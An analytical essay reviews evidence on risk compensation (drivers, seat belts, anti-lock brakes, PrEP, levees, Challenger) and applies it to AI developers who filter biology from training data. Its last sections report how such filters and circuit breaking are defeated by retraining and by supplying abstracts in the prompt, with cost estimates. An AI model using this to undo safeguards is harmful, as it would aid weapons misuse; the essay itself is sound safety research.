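Researchers suspected that drivers compensate for safety improvements before anyone had measured it. In 1938 Gibson and Crooks wrote that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because a driver would soon learn the car's new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before. The literature review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes that passage and credits Lave and Weber (1970) with first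 applying the idea to compulsory safety equipment.

### Peltzman and the price of driving fast

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the effects of these requirements in a 1975 paper, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*.

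Peltzman treated fast or aggressive driving, which he called driving intensity, as a trade-off in which people accept a higher chance of being killed in order to get home sooner or enjoy the drive. Safety equipment reduces that added risk, and people usually do more of something when its drawbacks shrink. A driver who speeds up a little may still be safer than he was without the equipment, but pedestrians on his route are exposed to the extra speed and get no protection from the equipment.

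The theory implies that drivers will give up some of the safety gain but doesn't specify how much, so Peltzman estimated the amount from US records for 1947 to 1972. He used the years before the rules to estimate how the death rate varied with income, alcohol, speed, young drivers, the cost of an accident and a trend over time. He then projected what the rate would have been without the rules and found that it was about the same as the actual rate. Pedestrians made up a larger share of deaths and drivers a smaller share, and accidents that damaged property had increased.

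The result Peltzman put forward "most confidently" was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", which is an offset of about 1. His sentence opens a chapter of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). The abstract of his short book *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) makes a milder claim, that the evidence is broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

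Peltzman had no comparison group of drivers unaffected by the rules, so his conclusion depended on his projection of how many people would have died without them. If that projection was too low, he would have missed lives that the rules saved. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, contrasted Peltzman's conclusion with studies that had found far fewer deaths among people wearing seat belts and in cars that met the standards. Reanalysis of Peltzman's data also found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates in years before the rules, which makes its projections for later years unreliable.

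Other economists tried the same approach with better data. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the model and found that the rules had saved many lives, with little or no sign of offsetting behaviour. According to Vrolix, Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the records to 1981 and accounted for car weight, lorry traffic and the shares of driving on rural roads and motorways. They found some additional deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far fewer than the lives saved inside cars.

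Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, avoided the projection by looking at individual vehicles. He used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, allowing for their type and age. He estimated that about 37,000 more people would have died in those four years without the federal standards. If drivers of the safer cars had become more reckless, those cars should have killed more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but they killed somewhat fewer. The dual brakes would have prevented some collisions, which could hide a small increase in recklessness but not an offset near 1.

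### Wilde's fixed target

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, made the much stronger claim in 1982 that each person has a target level of risk. In his account, people keep comparing the danger they feel with the danger they are willing to accept, and when a road feels safer than their target, they take more risks until the two match. Wilde called this *risk homeostasis* because it works like the process that keeps body temperature steady.

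Peltzman's theory is compatible with an offset of any size, but Wilde's requires an offset of about 1, at least in the long run, for any measure that doesn't change people's target level of risk. Better cars and roads would then bring no lasting safety benefit. Wilde thought governments should instead change the target, by rewarding people for driving safely or avoiding crashes and punishing them for driving dangerously or crashing.

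His claim is about accidents per hour of road use. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on safety at work, explains that other measures may still reduce accidents per mile, because a safer car lets people travel further in an hour for the same danger. So a fall in deaths per mile would not refute him. But US road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012. If the target had stayed fixed, the time Americans spent on the road would have had to fall by as much, but they were driving much more.

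The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik objected in 2004 that the theory can explain any finding if its defenders can reply that the target itself must have fallen, as Masliah (2018) recounts in *Risk Compensation*. If the number of accidents stays the same, the target has not changed, and if it falls, the target must have changed. Wilde gave no way to measure a target separately, so no count of accidents could prove him wrong. Masliah adds that some of the probabilities are extremely small and that people are bad at understanding small probabilities, so it is hard to believe that they are guided by them so precisely.

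The usual example in Wilde's favour is Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their old level after about a year according to Vrolix, or closer to two years according to others. Drivers evidently took more care while the change frightened them. But they may have relaxed just because they learned that it was less dangerous than they had feared, which would not require the fixed target level of risk in Wilde's theory. Vrolix reports broad agreement, even among people who reject that theory, that road users adapt to some safety measures.

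### Seat-belt laws

A seat belt protects the person wearing it but not people outside the car. Vrolix cites estimates that seat belts cut front-seat occupants' risk of death by 40 to 50 per cent. If belts make drivers careless, pedestrian and cyclist deaths should rise after a seat-belt law, and many studies have looked for such an increase.

Britain's seat-belt law took effect on 31 January 1983. Harvey and Durbin studied monthly casualties from 1969 to the end of 1984 and found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent after the law. Deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. Because the law covered the whole country from the same day, they had no unaffected region for comparison, and they did not rule out other causes.

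American states passed their seat-belt laws at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without them. Evans and Graham used records from 50 states for 1975 to 1987. The laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8 per cent, roughly what engineers had predicted. Some states had a weaker law, under which police could fine people for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for something else. Under these weaker laws, deaths rose by 3.4 per cent among motorcyclists, 8.7 per cent among pedestrians and 14.3 per cent among cyclists.

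Far fewer people die outside cars than inside them. In the 1980s and 1990s, the United States had roughly 35,000 occupant deaths a year and 5,000 deaths among people outside cars. An 8 per cent fall in occupant deaths would save about 2,800 lives a year. Even if deaths among everyone outside cars had risen by the 14.3 per cent found for cyclists, about 715 more people would have died each year. The offset would be 715 / 2,800, or about 0.26.

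Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on the proportion of people actually wearing belts in each state and year, which most earlier researchers lacked. The data cover the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and the main analysis uses 556 combinations of state and year. They estimated the effect of belt use in three ways. The table gives the percentage change in deaths per mile driven when belt use rises by 1 per cent.

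| Method | People in cars | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Compare all states and years | +0.11 | +0.16 |
| Compare each state with itself over time | −0.05 | −0.12 |
| Use only the changes in belt use that laws produced | −0.13 | −0.04 |

In the simplest comparison, seat belts appear to increase deaths, probably because people are more likely to wear them where driving is dangerous. Comparing each state with itself over time removes the lasting differences between states, but a bad year for accidents could still persuade people to wear belts. The last method avoids this problem too, by using changes in belt use that came from laws. Legislators passed these laws when the political timetable allowed, and Cohen and Einav found no sign that rising deaths had prompted them, so these changes are unlikely to be a response to danger.

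Estimates from that method clearly show that seat belts save the lives of people in cars, but the effect on people outside cars is too small to distinguish from zero. Some earlier studies had found that belts endangered pedestrians. Cohen and Einav could reproduce that finding with the simplest comparison, so they think it resulted from the earlier studies' method.

Their estimate for people outside cars is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.121. At the top of the 95 per cent range, a 10 per cent rise in belt use would kill about 98 more of them a year, roughly a fifth as many as the 465 or so people it would save in cars. The data are also consistent with no extra deaths among people outside cars.

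One of Cohen and Einav's results does not fit the others. When they left out belt use and estimated the effect of the laws directly, deaths outside cars were about 9 per cent higher under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Risk compensation could explain this, but these strict laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and the weaker ones by 11, so the weaker laws should have had perhaps half the effect, and they had almost none. The increase, which they did not explain, also disappeared in another version of the calculation.

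Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the US road-safety agency had forecast. Treating the agency's forecast as the expected gain gives an offset of about 0.5 to 0.7. But Cohen and Einav attribute the gap to the forecast, which relied on belt use among drivers in fatal crashes instead of the roadside counts behind the national figure. The formula gives the same offset whether people drove worse or the forecast was too high, so a smaller gain than expected is not enough to show risk compensation.

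Later research supports the finding that seat-belt laws protect people in cars. Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the earlier estimates, added data up to 2019 and used newer methods that allow a law's effect to differ between states and change over time. They found that the stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 per cent, according to *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

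Researchers in Canada compared drivers in Newfoundland, which had begun to enforce a seat-belt law, with drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Belt use rose from 16 to 77 per cent in Newfoundland when enforcement began, and hardly changed in Nova Scotia. The researchers measured speeds, gaps between cars, behaviour at amber lights, and turns across oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders began driving more slowly on expressways.

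A Dutch experiment on people who habitually refused to wear seat belts found the opposite. They put belts on at the experimenter's request. *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an ISHN article by a researcher who had run a similar test with go-karts, reports that they drove faster with the belt than without it, followed other cars more closely and braked later. Novelty alone doesn't explain the difference from Newfoundland, because most belted drivers there were also new to belts. The Dutch subjects were the most determined refusers, and such people may be unusually willing to trade safety for speed. If so, compensation would be greatest among the last people to accept a safety measure, and it might not show up in an average over all drivers.

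### Anti-lock brakes and airbags

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. They have clear advantages on test tracks. One analysis of German crash records predicted that fitting them to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent.

In Aschenbrenner and Biehl's Munich taxi study, drivers were randomly assigned cabs with anti-lock brakes or otherwise identical cabs with ordinary brakes. This is a much better design than comparing buyers, because people who pay extra for safer brakes may be more careful to begin with. Over three years, the cabs with anti-lock brakes crashed at least as often as the others, although they had different kinds of crash.

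If the prediction for German cars also applied to these cabs, the offset was about 1, or slightly more. But the prediction covered severe crashes by all sorts of motorists, while the study counted crashes by professional drivers in one city. Anti-lock brakes can also increase some kinds of crash without making anyone overconfident, because a driver who can still steer in an emergency may steer off the road. By one estimate from 2004, they reduced crashes between vehicles by 18 per cent and increased the number of cars leaving the road by 35 per cent.

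In 2006 Winston, Maheshri and Mannering studied anti-lock brakes and airbags using data on individual drivers. They corrected for the fact that safety-conscious people were more likely to have cars with these devices, which would otherwise have made the devices look more effective than they were. They found no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had cancelled out the added safety by driving faster. Taken literally, that is another offset of about 1. However, they inferred the faster driving from the missing benefit, and a study can fail to detect a real but modest benefit.

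Vrolix describes several studies in which drivers compensated more for equipment that prevents accidents than for equipment that makes them less harmful. Lund and O'Neill suggested in 1986 that this is because drivers respond to equipment whose effects they can feel. A driver with better brakes feels the difference whenever he slows down and learns how much later he can brake, but he feels no effect from an airbag until he crashes. Sagberg and colleagues likewise found more compensation for anti-lock brakes than for airbags, and Harless and Hoffer found stronger support for risk compensation with studded snow tyres than with equipment that only reduces injuries.

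### Hedlund's four conditions

James Hedlund reviewed the risk compensation debate in a lecture, published in 2000, to an injury prevention conference in New Delhi. He asked when people "use up" the additional safety and arrived at four conditions, which Vrolix sets out.

One condition for risk compensation is that people notice the safety measure. Drivers can hardly respond to something they don't know about, and they are most likely to respond if it changes how the car feels, as brakes and studded tyres do. This is a problem for Peltzman's original argument, because several of the 1960s rules concerned parts that few drivers think about, such as energy-absorbing steering columns, which look like any others.

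The measure must also affect the person. It may make the task physically easier, as better brakes do, or harder, as a helmet does for a motorcyclist who finds it uncomfortable. It may also change the person's attitude to driving or how dangerous the road seems. The same measure will make some drivers feel much safer and leave others indifferent.

Drivers also need a motive to take more risk. A driver who feels safer has no reason to speed up if he is in no hurry and does not enjoy driving fast. Hedlund included people's needs, preferences and habits under motive, and Vrolix calls motivation the key to most discussions of risk compensation. A taxi driver has an obvious motive, since finishing a trip quickly lets him take another passenger sooner.

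Finally, people can compensate for a safety measure only if they have enough control over their own behaviour to change it. Motorists have a great deal of control because police enforce most traffic laws loosely. A train driver whose equipment limits his speed has much less freedom to go faster, even if new brakes make him feel safer.

Compensation is unlikely unless all four conditions are met, but even then it may not occur, and the conditions do not predict its size. They explain the behavior of the Munich taxi drivers well, since the drivers could feel the brakes, had a reason to hurry and chose their own speed. They explain seat belts less well. Drivers notice a belt, are often in a hurry and control their speed, so only the condition about effect can explain the weak response to seat-belt laws. The belt does not change how the car handles, and perhaps most people soon stop thinking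 about it. An AI developer knows about its own filter and chooses its other safeguards, so it meets at least the conditions about noticing and control.

Elvik's own list, from 2004, makes finer distinctions. He expected more compensation when a measure makes a large physical difference, such as a much longer view of the road ahead, and when people were already adjusting to the danger it removes. For example, drivers slow down on a narrow road, so they will probably speed up when engineers widen it. He also expected more compensation when drivers stand to gain from the change, and when a crash would do little damage to the vehicle.

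### How much people usually give back

Recent work has not produced a single estimate of risk compensation that applies to all safety measures. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023), a study of Israeli police records, reviews earlier research and reports mixed results even for bicycle helmets. One study found that helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed, while another found that men rode faster in a helmet and women did not. In a third, cyclists who said they always wore a helmet took more risks than those who said they didn't. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, nevertheless concluded that helmets had reduced injuries and found limited evidence of harm.

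Most road-safety researchers now accept that people compensate for some safety measures and not for others, and that compensation generally cancels less than half of the direct benefit. The best seat-belt studies are consistent with no offset at all. Better data did not support the old finding that compensation cancelled the entire benefit of the 1960s car rules. The strongest remaining example is the Munich taxis, where drivers could feel the extra safety each time they braked and could earn money by taking more risk.

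## Evidence from medicine, flood defence and organisations, and how well it fits AI developers

Drivers mostly decide alone and within seconds, whereas an AI developer takes months to decide how to train and release a model, with many people involved. Researchers have also looked for risk compensation where decisions are slower, among patients, parents, people who build near rivers and organisations that run dangerous technology.

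### Preventive HIV drugs and condoms

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is a medicine that people without HIV take, usually as a daily tablet, to avoid catching it. Condoms also protect against HIV, but many people would rather not use them, much as a developer would rather not turn customers away. *Individual HIV Risk versus Population Impact of Risk Compensation* describes the concern that people will substitute PrEP for condoms instead of using both.

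In a French survey of men who have sex with men, up to 27 per cent said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42 per cent said they might use them less. *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* reports the survey but adds that no PrEP trial up to then had found such a change.

Many early trials of HIV-prevention drugs could hardly have detected risk compensation, because they gave some participants the drug and others a placebo (a dummy tablet) without telling anyone which. As *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* points out, people who don't know whether they are protected are unlikely to change what they do. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* is therefore less reassuring than its title suggests, because iPrEx was a placebo trial.

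*Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)* (McCormack, Dunn and colleagues, 2016) avoided this problem by telling everyone what they were getting. The trial enrolled 544 men at 13 sexual health clinics in England, all of whom had recently had anal sex without a condom, and randomly assigned them to start PrEP either immediately or a year later. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV (1.2 per 100 men a year), against 20 in the delayed group (9.0 per 100), a reduction of 86 per cent. One of the three had probably caught HIV before his first tablet, and the other two should have run out of tablets months earlier.

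These figures allow a rough estimate of the offset. In iPrEx, the drug cut infections by 92 per cent among participants with detectable amounts of it in their bodies. If we assume PrEP should have worked as well in England, *A* is 9.0, *B* is 0.72 and *C* is 1.2, so the offset is about 0.06. The English trial was small, and if PrEP prevented only 64 per cent of infections, the low end of the trial's range, the offset would be about 0.3. Even 0.3 is probably too high, because this calculation counts infections that may have come from missed tablets as the result of careless behaviour.

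Condoms also protect against infections that PrEP doesn't prevent, such as gonorrhoea and chlamydia. McCormack and colleagues found no difference in these infections between the two groups, despite "a suggestion of risk compensation" among some of the men taking PrEP. Other studies in which people knew they were taking the drug are less reassuring. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* cites a review of 16 such studies among men who have sex with men, most of which found signs of more sex without condoms. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users in Madrid and found that condom use fell while the number of partners stayed the same, but it had no comparison group.

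Danish records show why such findings are hard to interpret. *Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) compared rates of chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis among 1,326 PrEP users in and around Copenhagen before and after they started taking it. The rate rose from 35.3 to 81.2 infections per 100 people a year. Much of this rise came from extra testing, because clinics screen PrEP users every three to six months and find infections that might otherwise go unnoticed. After adjustment for testing and age, the increase was 35 per cent.

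They then plotted chlamydia and gonorrhoea cases week by week and found that the rise began 10 to 20 weeks before people started PrEP. They concluded that people seek PrEP when they are already taking more risks. However, a recent infection can qualify someone for PrEP in Denmark, which raises the count just before they start. When the team left out the last six months before PrEP, the increase was 91 per cent, although they warn that this makes the earlier rate look too low. The timing is good evidence that PrEP did not cause the whole rise, but it could still have caused some of it.

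Anyone who counts filtered models with public weights will face the same difficulty, because the decision to publish may have come first.

Two features of PROUD also limit what we can learn from it about developers. Its participants were already having sex without condoms, so they had little caution left to lose. The trial also counted infections that condoms prevent and PrEP doesn't. Like condoms, refusals and monitoring have a wider use, since they also protect against fraud, hacking and many other kinds of misuse. If a developer filters biology out of its training data and then cuts its whole monitoring team, it loses protection against these other kinds of misuse, and a test of biological risk alone would not detect the loss.

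### Face masks and child-resistant caps

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some health officials feared that people who wore face masks would wash their hands less or stand closer together. Eleanor Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau argued in the *BMJ* in 2020 that this fear lacked evidence. They cited six trials in which researchers gave masks to households and recorded hand-washing. Mask wearers did not wash their hands less in any of the trials, though none was designed to test for risk compensation. Mantzari and her colleagues argued that the belief in risk compensation was the greater danger to public health, because it could delay measures that work.

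The mask trials are a good reason not to assume that every new safety measure causes risk compensation, but they are weak evidence about how people behave when they have a lot to gain from it. Someone who stops washing their hands saves a minute or so a day, whereas a developer who stops monitoring saves the salaries of a whole team.

Child-resistant caps on medicine bottles have a worse record. The United States began to require them for aspirin and some other drugs in 1972. By 1975, cases of children under five swallowing aspirin had fallen by 41 per cent and reported deaths by 63 per cent. But a limit on the number of children's aspirin tablets in a bottle took effect at almost the same time, so we cannot attribute all of the decline to the caps.

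In a 1984 analysis, the economist Kip Viscusi found that safety caps had made no significant difference to aspirin poisonings, while poisonings from painkillers in general had been rising faster since 1972. He attributed this to parents becoming less careful with medicines. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open, and others left bottles within a child's reach because they believed the caps were "child proof". He thought this carelessness had spread to products without safety caps.

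Viscusi inferred parents' behaviour from the number of poisonings, but other evidence is more favourable to the caps. In *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993), the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) stated that caps on aspirin and prescription medicines may have saved about 700 children's lives. According to CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, the estimate allowed for the general fall in accidental deaths among children and for changes in how much of these drugs people bought. The commission counted deaths while Viscusi counted poisonings, and deaths could fall without a matching fall in poisonings if children who struggle with a cap swallow fewer tablets. The commission was also evaluating a policy it helped to run.

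If Viscusi was right about the spillover, the caps did little harm on the bottles that had them, and the damage came from other medicines in the home. Describing a model as "filtered" could similarly lead a developer's staff to relax about subjects that the filter never covered.

### Building behind a levee

A levee is an embankment that keeps a river from flooding nearby land. Once the land seems safe, people build on it, and a flood that breaks through or rises over the levee can then do more damage than if nobody had built it. Geographers call this the levee effect.

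Suppose 100 houses stand on a flood plain and a flood destroys them all once every ten years on average. The expected loss is 10 houses a year. A levee reduces such floods to one a century, which lowers the expected loss to 1 house a year. But because of the levee, people build 500 more houses, which raises the expected loss to 6 a year. The offset, meaning the share of the levee's benefit lost to the new building, is (6 − 1) / (10 − 1), or about 0.56. If the town grows beyond 1,000 houses, the offset exceeds 1 and the expected loss is higher than it was before the levee.

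The worst disaster grows well before new houses cancel out the levee's reduction in expected loss. With 600 houses on the plain, the levee still prevents nearly half the expected loss, but a single flood now destroys six times as many houses as before. An average can hide this increase, which matters for filtering because people fear one enormous biological attack much more than many small ones.

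The levee effect resembles an open-weight release more than it resembles weaker refusals or monitoring, because a town cannot easily move off the flood plain and a release is similarly hard to reverse. The release is harder to fix in one respect, since a town can still raise its levee after the houses are built, but a developer cannot improve the data filtering for a model that people have already downloaded.

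The comparison with levees has limits. Houses built on a flood plain give people somewhere to live, so a town may sensibly accept some added flood risk, and a useful open model has benefits too. Some families might also have built there without the levee, so it may not have caused all of the new building.

### Organisations that trust their backups

Organisations that run dangerous technology resemble AI developers more closely than patients or parents do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Guards who back each other up are a form of *redundancy* (more than one way to do a vital job), and Sagan thought redundancy could backfire through common-mode failures, shirking and overcompensation.

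A *common-mode failure* is one fault that disables all the backups together. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of a jet engine that catches fire and destroys the others. Sagan assumed that 40 per cent of engine failures do this. Suppose also that each engine fails on one flight in ten and that the aircraft can fly on any one engine. With a single engine, it crashes on 10 per cent of flights. A second engine reduces this to 8.2 per cent, but a third raises it to 11.5 per cent, because the added danger of a fire outweighs the benefit of another spare.

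A guard who works for the enemy can cause the same kind of failure. In a panel discussion published by CISAC (2017), Stanford University's centre for international security, Sagan gave the example of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, whose security staff added guards when she received death threats in 1984. By Sagan's account, one of the new guards was a cousin of her favourite guard, and the two men arranged to be on duty together and shot her.

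An AI developer could create a common-mode failure by using one list of terms both to filter its training data and to screen users' requests. A topic missing from the list would get past both safeguards. Publishing the weights has a similar effect, because it undermines monitoring and refusals at the same time.

*Shirking* means doing a job less carefully because other people are also doing it. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspected, without proof, that they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. At an AI company, the people who train refusals might leave biology to the filtering team, while the filtering team counts on refusals to catch whatever the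 filter misses, so that the company's safeguards weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them.

Sagan's term *overcompensation* means using added safety to do more dangerous things, which is risk compensation by an organisation. Farnam Street quotes an account that explains the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster this way.

Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket. The secondary ring was meant to hold if hot gas burned through the primary one. On 27 January 1986, the night before the launch, the launch site was colder than it had been at any previous launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the primary ring might be slow to seal because cold makes a ring less springy.

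Four senior managers at the company at first supported a delay. Then an official from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reminded them about the secondary ring. One of the managers later said they had reasoned that, even if the engineers were right to worry about the primary ring, "the secondary O-ring would seat". All four changed their minds, and NASA launched the next day. The cold had stiffened both rings. Hot gas escaped through the joint and set fire to the shuttle's fuel, and all seven people on board died.

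Other explanations for the decision to launch could also be true. The official inquiry emphasised the pressure on NASA to launch on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had followed rules that had gradually come to allow abnormal risks, and that the engineers lacked the data to support their warning. The managers also gave their reasons after the disaster, when they had to defend themselves. Still, *Challenger* is good evidence that a group of experts can treat a backup as a reason to go ahead, even in conditions that would disable it.

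The managers trusted the rings because neither the tests nor earlier flights had shown both rings failing together. A developer could make the same mistake if it tested a filter only by questioning the unmodified model. Those tests would not cover an attacker who retrains the model, and the model's refusals would probably fail then too.

Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's results depend on his assumptions, because nobody had public data on how strong these effects are. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 per cent effective alone, and supposed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then about 84 per cent effective, and six are useless. Bunn supposed instead that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its previous level. Five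 guards together are then about 92 per cent effective, and adding more reduces this only slowly.

Bunn also described how redundancy can make people work harder. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run away from an attack because they had no hope of winning. A larger force might persuade them to stay and fight. Similarly, AI developers' staff who think anyone can get past a model's refusals might work harder on those refusals if data filtering made the model possible to defend.

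Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's ideas into a computer simulation of a guarded site. An earlier version of the paper reports that overcompensation alone did not make the site less secure, but left it in a condition where a common-mode failure easily could. A simulation shows only what its assumptions imply, but the danger is plausible for AI developers. A company that filters its data and cuts its monitoring might be about as safe as before in an ordinary year, but have nothing left to stop an attacker who gets around the filter.

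### Comparing developers with the people in these studies

The decision makers in these cases differ in who suffers from a mistake and whether they can correct it.

| Who decides | Who is harmed by a mistake | Can they return to the old precautions? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver with better brakes | The driver and other road users | Yes, immediately |
| Person taking PrEP | That person and their partners | Yes, immediately |
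| Parent with a child-resistant cap | The child | Yes, immediately |
| People building behind a levee | Mostly the people who live there | Only at great expense |
| *Challenger* managers | The crew | Not after the launch |
| AI developer | Mostly strangers | Yes for its own service, but not for published weights |

James Hedlund's four conditions for risk compensation, which he drew up with drivers in mind, can also apply to AI developers. One condition is that people notice the safety measure. An AI company's staff may notice a filter too much, because they see the model's lower scores on hazardous questions before every launch and may never see an attack.

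The measure also has to affect the people who might relax. A developer meets this condition only in part, because a filter mostly protects strangers. The developer therefore has less reason than a driver to feel relieved when the measure works, although a filter may make it easier to persuade the company's own managers to approve a release. But the developer also has less reason to keep its other safeguards, so evidence from drivers and patients, who mostly protect themselves, could underestimate how much a developer would relax.

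Risk compensation also requires a motive, and the cost of other safeguards and pressure from rivals give AI developers a strong one. This makes them more like the Munich taxi drivers than people wearing masks. Dedication can be a motive as well as greed. Norman observed that the most dedicated workers will defeat a safeguard that keeps them from their work, for example by propping open a locked door. A researcher who wants biologists to have a useful model could similarly remove its refusals.

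The last condition is control, and a developer has even more of it than a driver, who is constrained by traffic and the police. A developer therefore fully meets three of the conditions and partly meets the other, which makes AI companies a likely place for risk compensation if it happens anywhere.

Risk compensation is less likely among AI developers than among drivers, who make split-second judgements, because developers decide in committees where somebody can object and ask for more time. But objections can be overruled, as they were when Morton Thiokol's engineers argued against the Challenger launch in a meeting with their managers. A committee can also spread responsibility so thinly that nobody feels answerable for dropping a safeguard.

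Developers can also test the effect of relaxing a safeguard, whereas a driver never finds out how much his speeding has raised his own chance of a crash. A developer can pay skilled people to attack the filtered model with its refusals weakened or its monitoring turned off, and compare the results before changing anything for real users. Similarly, Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that American nuclear plants already stage, with harmless weapons, to find out how the size of a guard force affects its performance. Tests on the model can't measure how many people want to build a weapon, but they can measure how much help it would give those people. They are useful only if the company runs them and is willing to act on a bad result.

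Reputation, the law and outside testers restrain companies more than they restrain parents or patients. These restraints protect some safeguards better than others. Outside testers can measure how often a hosted model refuses dangerous requests, so they would probably notice a sharp drop but miss a cut in monitoring. Anyone can test the filter thoroughly once the weights are public, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

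The most important difference between PrEP and filtering is probably how well PrEP works. People who take the tablets as prescribed could stop using condoms completely and still be very unlikely to catch HIV. A developer could safely relax its other safeguards to the same degree only if its filter worked almost as well, including against people who retrain the model or give it the missing documents.

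## How much filtering protects, and how much relaxation would cancel the gain

Researchers measure how much a filter protects by asking models trained on the filtered data questions, giving them documents on the missing subject, and retraining them to see how quickly the knowledge returns. The same filter can look nearly perfect in one test and almost useless in another, so a developer who has seen only the good result could relax its other safeguards far too much.

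### What filtered models know

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained the models only until they could reach 50 per cent on a public test of weapons-related biology, so the models were weaker than other open models of that size.

The test offers four answers to each question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so the team made two harder versions. For one, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the other, they hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability. They also gave the models MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

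| Model | Options shown | Options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword filter, with a classifier in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, the model with the stricter filter kept 10.4 points of the unfiltered model's 18.0-point lead over guessing. The stricter filter therefore removed between two-fifths and nearly all of the measurable knowledge, depending on the test format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models pick up general tricks for multiple-choice questions, in which case the hidden-options result is the better measure of knowledge.

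The filter in Anthropic's experiment removed only about a third of the model's lead over guessing, and Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the filter could have removed anywhere from a quarter to two-fifths of that lead.

These results apply to factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on precise facts that appear in only a small part of a model's training data. They don't expect it to work on general tendencies such as abusiveness, because a model needs no special facts to be abusive.

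### When somebody supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers to produce 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

*Circuit breaking*, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a harmful subject comes up, worked better. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer. The combination also helped against prompts that began with a series of solved examples. The two defences complement each other, since filtering is more resistant to retraining and circuit breaking is more resistant to information supplied in the prompt.

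However, an attacker can retrain a model and then supply it with the abstracts. When O'Brien and colleagues did both, none of the defences they tested held.

Answering a question from an abstract falls far short of helping with a weapon, so this test may exaggerate the danger. But it does show that monitoring and refusals are the most important safeguards to keep after filtering, because on a hosted model they could still catch someone who pastes in a dangerous paper.

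### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Before *Deep Ignorance*, researchers could usually undo the protections on an open model within a few hundred steps of further training (each step adjusts the weights once). In that paper, O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected only by post-training.

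Filtering also held up when the team trained the models further on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on weapons-related biology stayed the same, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapts an open model for its own use could therefore accidentally remove safeguards such as circuit breaking, but probably not the effect of the filter.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate from the reported computing time that a 10,000-step attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about $50, and in any case less than $100. This assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model.

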